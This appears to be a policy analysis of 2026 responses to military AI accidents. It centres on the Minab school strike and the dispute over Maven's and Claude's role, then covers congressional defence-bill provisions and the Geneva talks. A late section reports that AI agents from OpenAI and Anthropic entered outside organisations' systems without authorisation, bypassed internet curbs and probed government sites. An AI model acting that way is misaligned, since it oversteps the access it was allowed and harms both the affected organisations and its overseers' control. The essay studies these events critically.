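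| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | An officer at headquarters, identification equipment and procedures | Air Force control over firing, and training | 2, with some influence on level 3 |
| Lohatla gun, 2007 | None, according to the board | A sheared pin | Withdrawal of the guns, with a redesign recommended | 1 |
| Kabul, 2021 | None known | Errors of execution and confirmation bias | Civilian-harm plan, largely cut from 2025 | 2 |

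None of these cases went beyond level 3. The two Patriot shootdowns are the most likely to have reached it, because they may have contributed to a directive issued nine years later, though that directive had several causes.

The two Patriot cases are also the nearest real events to the invented drone-swarm accident. In both, software misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies, people on the operators' own side died, and the public soon knew. The response was much as the swarm example would predict, with temporary restrictions on the weapon, better training and demands for software that could tell friend from foe. Britain had lost two airmen to an ally's weapon and had as much right to demand more as Spain and Denmark had after the nuclear crashes. But it was fighting alongside the United States and depended on Patriot to protect its own troops from missiles.

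The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 differ from the invented case in ways that weaken the comparison. They killed three people, not forty, and no footage made them a public spectacle. More importantly, nobody in 2003 had drafted rules for advanced AI, because very few people expected it soon. A politician who wanted to draw a broad lesson from Patriot would have found no bill to support, no safety institute to consult and no company selling the same kind of software to the public. All three exist in 2026, so the record before then is much better evidence of how armed forces handle their own accidents than of what a legislature would do now.

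## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab and the dispute over AI's part in it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war. Investigators of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns knew that the software had displayed missiles where there were none, but nobody outside the US government has comparable evidence about the Minab strike. Officials have since described old intelligence, a rushed campaign and too much trust in AI, but only anonymously. By early December the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

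### What happened on 28 February

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Using video, satellite images and interviews, Associated Press reporters found that teachers called parents to pick up their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father drove away with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., half an hour after state media announced that schools would close.

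The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. According to Hindustan Times, Bloomberg later reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. TIME (2026) reported that Iranian state media displayed fragments near the ruins and that experts found parts consistent with a Tomahawk. TIME could not confirm where the fragments came from, but the Pentagon had published video of warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Donald Trump suggested that another country could have fired the missile, and months later he still said he didn't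 think it was the United States. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, noted that as of June the government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

### The number of dead

Counting was difficult because Iran shut down the internet when the war began and kept most foreign journalists out. The figures vary by date and by who was counting.

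| Who gave the figure | When | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital | 28 February | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iranian state media | The following days | About 150, then 168 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | By mid-March | At least 175 |
| The prosecutor in Minab | Early April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg | Autumn | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
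| Airwars | October | At least 157, with at least 95 wounded |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports it as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The Airwars figure is only one higher, so about 156 is the best-supported total. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the site a girls' school.

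The higher figures date from the first weeks. The number 168 seems to have changed meaning as it spread. The Associated Press gave it as state media's total, whereas CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported 168 children plus 14 teachers. American politicians kept using the early numbers. In a letter of 13 July, Democratic senators demanded the inquiry's findings, cited at least 175 deaths and said this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

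Iran also used the strike for propaganda, as Amnesty International complained in March. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, while the Associated Press could find no public list of the victims' names. Human Rights Watch (2026) did match some names on the lists it had seen to body bags and caskets. The exact death toll is uncertain, but there is no serious doubt that many children died.

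### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that satellite images showed a fence going up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The building was also painted in bright colors, and playgrounds were added. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, nevertheless continued to label the building a military target.

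In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

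The New York Times reported that the military relied on seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence had been visible from space for about three years. They should therefore have shown that the school was separate, and newer images would have helped only if someone had studied them properly.

The base was a fixed site that the US military had known about for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that it was probably on a list that Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, had built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers normally recheck the targets a day or two before a strike. A reviewer without older pictures for comparison would have had little reason to question the label. But Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

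In July CNN reported that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had shown that the intelligence was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior officers received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relayed. Two of CNN's three sources said the officers went ahead for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war.

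Military doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

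The speed of the campaign made all these checks harder. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff that Hegseth had begun a year earlier.

### Competing accounts of AI's role

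Within days, critics suspected that AI had been involved in the strike. News outlets had recently reported that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was still in the news. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI in its strikes on Iran. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played any part in the school strike.

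Most of the dispute is about the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and that the data company Palantir then took over. Senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

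Claude was one component of Maven, and accounts of what it did differ widely. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti wrote that it scanned and summarised documents. No public record shows which account is right, or whether Claude handled anything about the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude had apparently not played a decisive role and pointed to old data and the targeting process. Some critics of military AI thought the argument about Claude was a distraction, because Maven was already part of the military's routine infrastructure.

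Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti wrote that AI mainly helped to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners had selected this one in advance. He also argued that AI probably would not have made the mistake, because it can take in far more information than analysts can and a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

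That is plausible if somebody had set up a system to do the search, but it does not show that military AI reduces civilian deaths in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI had done so in Somalia.

In September Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger part in the strike. Officials involved in the internal inquiry said that faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI had contributed to it. According to the report, some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

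Both statements could be true if the software did everything Palantir promised but staff trusted it to do something else. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Staff had apparently assumed they already had such a check.

Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the targeting platform warned that the data were old, the officers overrode the warning, which is a failure of command. If staff were waiting for a warning that never came, they relied on the software too much. Both may have happened, because the staff who prepared the targets were not necessarily the officers who saw the alerts, and the platform that issued the alerts may not have been part of Maven.

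In November, former officials told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military used these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. On this view, AI could have contributed to the strike even if it never processed the file on the school, by helping planners assemble more targets than people could properly check.

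Central Command says that people make its targeting decisions. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) adds that the reporting does not show that AI independently chose the school. These points are a good answer to the claim that an autonomous weapon was responsible. They do not settle whether a person relied too much on decision-support software, because a person always makes the final decision when using it.

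Incident trackers have been less cautious. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that has at least two entries about the strike. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from March, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), from April, calls the contribution direct. Both summaries are poor evidence of what caused the strike, because an AI system wrote them months before Bloomberg's report, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. However, they show that a public record can list an event as an AI incident before anyone has established what the AI did.

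### The unpublished inquiry

The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July nobody had ordered this third stage, which his sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

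One of Cohen's sources suggested another motive, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat of an episode from a year earlier. A DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director lost his job afterward.

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April, which Central Command then withheld. The US official attributed the delay to having to examine failures that went back years and involved many people. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. In a letter of 24 July, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list for years after the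 analyst's warning, and who still had to approve the report.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesman described the investigation as ongoing. Congress was considering provisions to force the report's release, but it had not been released by the elections. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item from 72news.ru that drew on The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not given the causes of the strike.

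Publishing a report on Minab might not settle the argument about AI. The army's review of an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait became public in early December. Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a report of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blacked out, with little advice on how to prevent another such attack. A Minab report with similar redactions could confirm that staff relied on AI without revealing what Maven had shown them.

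### The UN mission's finding

In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a UN-backed fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission examined the Minab strike and another in Lamerd, where a weapon that scattered tungsten pellets killed 22 people. Its report is not binding, but courts could eventually use it as evidence.

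International law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, cites preliminary findings indicating that the school was itself the target of a precision strike, and argues that it was therefore not collateral damage from the strikes on the base. The duty to verify applies whatever software the attacker uses, so over-reliance on Maven would be a weak excuse for failing to check the building, even if it explained the failure.

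### Whether Minab was a military AI accident

The Minab strike was a military AI accident only if the harm was unintended and AI materially contributed to it. The harm was almost certainly unintended. American forces aimed at the building, but the reporting consistently indicates that they thought it belonged to the base. The UN mission's finding does not contradict this, since an attack can be unlawfully indiscriminate even if nobody meant to kill civilians. Nobody has produced evidence of a malfunction, so whether the strike was an AI accident depends on how people relied on AI and how much difference it made.

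The best evidence that AI made a material difference comes from officials who told Bloomberg that the inquiry's findings included over-reliance on AI. If staff failed to check the age of the data because they expected Maven to do it, their trust in the software removed a safeguard that might have saved the school.

However, the error began with people and old databases. The military did not need AI to find a fixed site it already had on file, and commanders reportedly ignored explicit warnings about the data. People make similar mistakes without AI, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988. No published log shows what Maven displayed about the school, and nobody has identified a check that staff skipped because of Maven.

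The strike probably qualifies as a case of over-reliance, with AI as a secondary cause. That judgement depends heavily on what anonymous officials told one news organisation about a report the public cannot read. It would be wrong if the full findings showed that the staff responsible for this target had not relied on Maven at all.

Even if the Minab strike qualifies, it is weak evidence about the dangers of advanced AI. People also heard changing explanations of the cause, first that AI was to blame, then that humans were, and six months later that humans had trusted AI too much. By then the first shock had passed, and few Americans had heard much about AI in the war.

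Specialists mostly proposed technical remedies. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they hoped better links between databases and more AI would reduce such errors, for instance by automatically comparing targets with Google Maps. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on agentic AI, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would respond to a failure by asking for a better system.

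Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, was more critical of the military. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. His diagnosis is also narrow, because it implies a need for more and better-trained targeting staff and has no bearing on how companies develop AI.

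## Policy responses in 2026 to the Minab strike and to AI company incidents

By early December 2026, the only remedies for the Minab strike known to be finished were software tools. Congress had drafted rules on military AI, but none had become law, and it is hard to show that the strike led Congress to draft them. That year, AI companies' own systems also caused incidents with no reported deaths, which changed how some companies develop AI, at least for a while.

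### Better checking software

Palantir's new checking tools are a level 1 response, and so is the targeting experts' proposal to check targets with more AI.

Whether such a tool reduces mistakes depends on how people behave once they have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers alone catch 60 of every 100 outdated entries. If a tool catches 90 and the reviewers become careless and find only one of the remaining ten, the total still rises to 91. But if the tool catches only 50 and the reviewers find a tenth of the rest, the total falls to 55. Some staff had reportedly already trusted Maven to do such checks. An official checking tool would give them a better reason to stop looking, so its accuracy matters a great deal, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published an error rate.

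### What the defence bill would require

Most of the proposals at levels 2 and 3 are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy and spending limits for the US armed forces. The House of Representatives and the Senate Armed Services Committee each wrote a version for 2027, and both cover military AI.

| Subject | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
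| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons, and AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human role | The Pentagon must set rules for approval, oversight and human involvement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with operators able to supervise, intervene and take manual control |
| Records | Systems must be open to audit | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
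| Failures | A programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses |
| Wider use of AI | A framework for deploying AI models rapidly | A department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" |

The House version would do more about planning software like Maven. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to such software and to retest systems quickly when they change. The Pentagon would still write the rules. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems needed oversight by Congress "at a minimum", but he thought the hard part would be loosening the restrictions promptly as AI improved.

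The Senate version would put more of the rules into statute. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, these include the Pentagon's existing review process, standards for human judgment, testing requirements and prohibited uses. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The committee also wants an assessment of whether relying on AI erodes essential military skills, a concern similar to the one about over-reliance at Minab.

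The Senate's ban would prohibit, among other uses, letting AI make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not cover AI that chooses targets for nuclear weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, had proposed a broader ban that included targeting on 2 June, but Arms Control Today reported that the committee left it out. The Senate's ban would also still allow the arrangement in the hypothetical false warning of a missile attack, because the software there only raised the alarm.

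The same text largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that they work, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the money is going towards more autonomy. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that Senate appropriators added $3 billion for a Pentagon group that develops and buys drones. The administration has also asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

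These positions are compatible if legislators think that reliable oversight will let the armed forces use AI more widely. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), which compares the two versions, describes innovation as generally a bright spot in an otherwise hostile relationship between Congress and the Pentagon. Neither party's committee leaders treated the Iran war as a reason to use less military AI.

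If either version had been law in February, it might not have saved the school, because a rule about human judgment would not have stopped the senior officers who reportedly overrode the warnings. But the record-keeping rules would have let investigators look up what Maven displayed about the building and when, instead of relying on interviews. The committees' summaries include no guarantee that anyone outside the government would see those records.

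### The bill in early December

The war with Iran delayed the bill. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on it from starting, which CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributed to their opposition to the administration's handling of the war. They also objected to the overall level of spending. Eight days later the House passed its version in a largely party-line vote, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

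Congressional staff began merging the two versions in September anyway. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reported on 17 November that the leaders of the two armed services committees planned to meet the following week and hoped for a compromise soon after. Holland & Knight thought a final bill likely, though not before December. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that Congress would probably settle the bill and defence spending at the same time, as Defense Daily's *Kaine* recorded. On 28 November, negotiators were still working on the final text, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

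AI doesn't appear in Holland & Knight's list of the major disputes over the bill, which includes spending, Iran, repair rights and the name of the department. The Senate provisions came mainly from Democrats and the Republican majority accepted them, so they have a good chance of surviving. The greater danger is that Congress runs out of time. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and the bill lapses if Congress doesn't finish it by early January. The ranking Democrat on the House committee was also unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

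Even a signed law might have limited effect. War on the Rocks, an online journal on national security, argued in the autumn that the administration had disputed Congress's authority to limit its power and had in some cases refused to follow recent defence laws. If the administration ignored a new law, Congress would have to enforce it through its control of spending, hearings or, in an extreme case, impeachment. Hegseth cut the staff of the civilian-protection centre even though a law required the centre to exist, so a statute on human judgment could be weakened in a similar way.

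The Pentagon, by contrast, gave AI a larger role in its revised targeting doctrine, which appeared in April, within about two months of the strike. The revision was probably under way before the strike, so it is poor evidence of what officials learned from Minab. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### The Geneva decision

The possible level 4 response was the decision by delegates in Geneva on 21 November to "elaborate" an accord on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

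The UN weapons convention works by consensus, so Russia could veto decisions. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with some binding parts. Countries that favoured strict rules, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) called the result watered down and blamed opposition from large arms producers.

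This is an agreement to keep negotiating, so it is at most a first step towards level 4. The Minab strike was unlikely to change it. The talks began before the strike and concern weapons that choose their own targets, whereas people chose the school. Campaigners cited Ukraine and Gaza as examples, not Minab. The country that fired the missiles was also among those resisting binding rules, and it could not be outvoted because the forum requires consensus.

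### Where the military proposals came from

Very few of these texts refer to Minab. The measures that clearly do are the senators' letters to Hegseth and the provisions that would force the Pentagon to release its report. Those provisions concern accountability for one strike and don't regulate AI. Neither the House committee's summary of its plan for Directive 3000.09 nor the Senate committee's summary of its AI provisions mentions the school. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute connected the House plan to the use of AI in planning strikes on Iran, which is a broader subject than one mistaken strike.

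The dates also count against the strongest version of the claim. The House subcommittee's print of its proposals is dated 21 May, and the Senate committee finished its text on 10 June. CNN reported the ignored warnings in July, and officials told Bloomberg about over-reliance on Maven in September. Both committees therefore took up the idea of regulating software that recommends targets before the public had good evidence that such software contributed to the strike. Suspicion may still have played a part, because more than 120 Democrats had asked Hegseth about AI in March.

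The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is at least as good an explanation. It began when the company refused to drop its contract safeguards, not with an accident, and it was about who should set limits on military AI. It left Congress to consider whether to write such limits into law, since a restriction that exists only in a contract lasts only as long as the supplier can refuse to drop it.

The bills from Democratic senators match the dispute closely, as several covered both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's safeguards. A mistaken strike on a school in Iran does not explain rules about surveillance of Americans. The Senate committee's text follows a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and it is less specific on surveillance than the other proposals. It also borrows heavily from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative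 Suhas Subramanyam.

Some ideas in the 2026 responses predate both events. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the 2012 directive, and a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons in 2023. In Kingdon's terms, these ideas were already in the policy stream, and the events of 2026 helped open a policy window for them.

The strike and the dispute overlapped in time, and Claude was part of Maven, so legislators probably did not separate them either. Minab was probably a minor cause of the level 3 proposals, alongside the dispute and the wider use of AI in the war. The final bill may give better evidence. If negotiators add a duty to check the age of targeting data before a strike, Minab would be the obvious source.

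### What AI companies' agents did, and what followed

Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-known incident happened in July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed it on the 16th, and four days later OpenAI said its own agents were the likely cause.

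Some of the responses limited AI development itself:

- OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's own *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
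- In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked this to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.
- OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

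The debate over the pace of AI development also became more public. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

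On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

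Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the 1963 hotline in that it lets rivals talk without requiring either to give anything up. If the two governments use it, it is a level 4 response that goes beyond weapons. Nobody has shown that the company incidents caused it. The incidents had made the idea of an AI incident concrete, but Trump and Xi were already holding a summit that also covered trade.

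### Whether any of this reached level 5

The company pauses and the accord concern AI development in general, and the Minab strike led to nothing comparable. They match level 5 in subject but fall well short of it in force, because the companies can resume training when they choose and the accord has no enforcement.

A binding federal law would settle the matter, and the leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July. It covers risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it applies only to developers of very large models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The Act would not cover an ordinary targeting program from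 a defence contractor.

The bill came a week after the Hugging Face disclosure and three days after OpenAI identified its agents, which is too little time to draft a law of this kind. The same two sponsors had already put forward an AI framework on 4 June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). So the bill is no better evidence that the company incidents changed the law than the defence bill is that the Minab strike did, though the incidents may have improved its chances of passing.

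Since then, the argument has been mostly about who should regulate. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that would leave risks of national and international scope to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Industry wants one standard for the whole country.

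As of 2 December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Over the past year, the federal government had tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency policy statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The question will pass to a Democratic House in January.

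The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also began too early to be a response to the incidents. The agency confirmed in September that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

The pauses are therefore the clearest effects of the company incidents, because the companies said the incidents prompted them. The accord is a likely effect, because it followed two months of news about such incidents and concerns the same companies. The bills and the inquiry were in progress before the incidents.

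### Why the responses differed

In the company incidents, everyone agreed that AI agents had entered the outside systems. OpenAI said so, and by 26 August the research organisations METR and Redwood had published their own reports. Officials described AI as one of several causes of the Minab strike, but only anonymously and six months afterwards. This difference fits the attribution criterion for an AI warning shot. The company incidents also came closer than Minab to the central fear in AI safety, because capable systems did things that nobody had authorised.

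Attribution cannot be the whole explanation, because many people suspected in March that AI had picked the school, and the public response then was still mostly about the war and Anthropic's contract.

**Disclosure.** Hugging Face disclosed the July incident within days, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. The Pentagon had finished much of its inquiry by April but still hadn't released it in December. Early disclosure let people discuss the causes of the July incident while the news was fresh. But the companies were not always prompt. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). And in the July incident, the best-known case, the victim, Hugging Face, spoke first. No Iranian authority could force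 the Pentagon to be as open, though Iran had every reason to publicise the deaths.

**Wartime politics.** The legislators who were angriest about Minab wanted above all to end the war. They used the defence bill as leverage, which also held up its AI provisions. In early December, Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026) reported on talks to limit military operations against Iran in return for more defence money. AI came up only as something to fund, when Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said that Congress had to "address our AI funding shortfall". The company incidents were not part of a war, so nobody needed to defend the agents as essential to victory.

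**Victims abroad.** The children of Minab had no representative in Congress, and their government was at war with the United States. The AI companies' agents, by contrast, entered systems belonging to organisations that could complain in public, and they also probed American government sites. Reform can still follow when the victims are foreign, as the civilian-harm plan did after the Kabul strike. But that plan came after the war had ended, under a defence secretary who wanted it.

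The ability to act alone may matter more than any of these. OpenAI's managers could stop a training run in a day without asking a rival or a legislature, and they could expect to restart it. A commander who stopped using Maven during a war would lose a tool that planners relied on daily, and the company that made it would lose a contract. Changing the law requires agreement in both cases, and the legislative records look much more alike. By early December Congress had passed neither the military provisions nor the general ones.

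### How far the comparison can go

The Minab strike and the company incidents cannot distinguish between the four or five explanations, because the explanations all predict the same policy responses. Minab combined unclear attribution, a secret inquiry, a war and foreign victims, and the company incidents involved none of these to the same degree. A useful third case would share some of these features, such as an accident at an American base in peacetime with clear evidence that AI was the cause.

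The company incidents were several events over a few months, each of which could renew attention to the earlier ones, while Minab was a single event. The company incidents also came later, when people may have been more worried about AI partly because of the war. If so, Minab contributed to the response to the company incidents, and treating the two as separate cases would miss that.

The record also covers companies better than the armed forces, because companies announced their pauses. The armed forces may have changed how staff use Maven without saying so, and outsiders could not tell a classified order from no response. Any such order would still be level 1 or 2, so it would not change the comparison at level 5.

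The policy responses to the Minab strike and to the company incidents could still change. The Pentagon's report might show that staff relied on AI far more than anyone has said, and a Democratic Congress has promised close oversight of the department. The FRONTIER Act could become law in 2027 and turn the voluntary accord into binding rules, or the companies could resume training and the accord could lapse.
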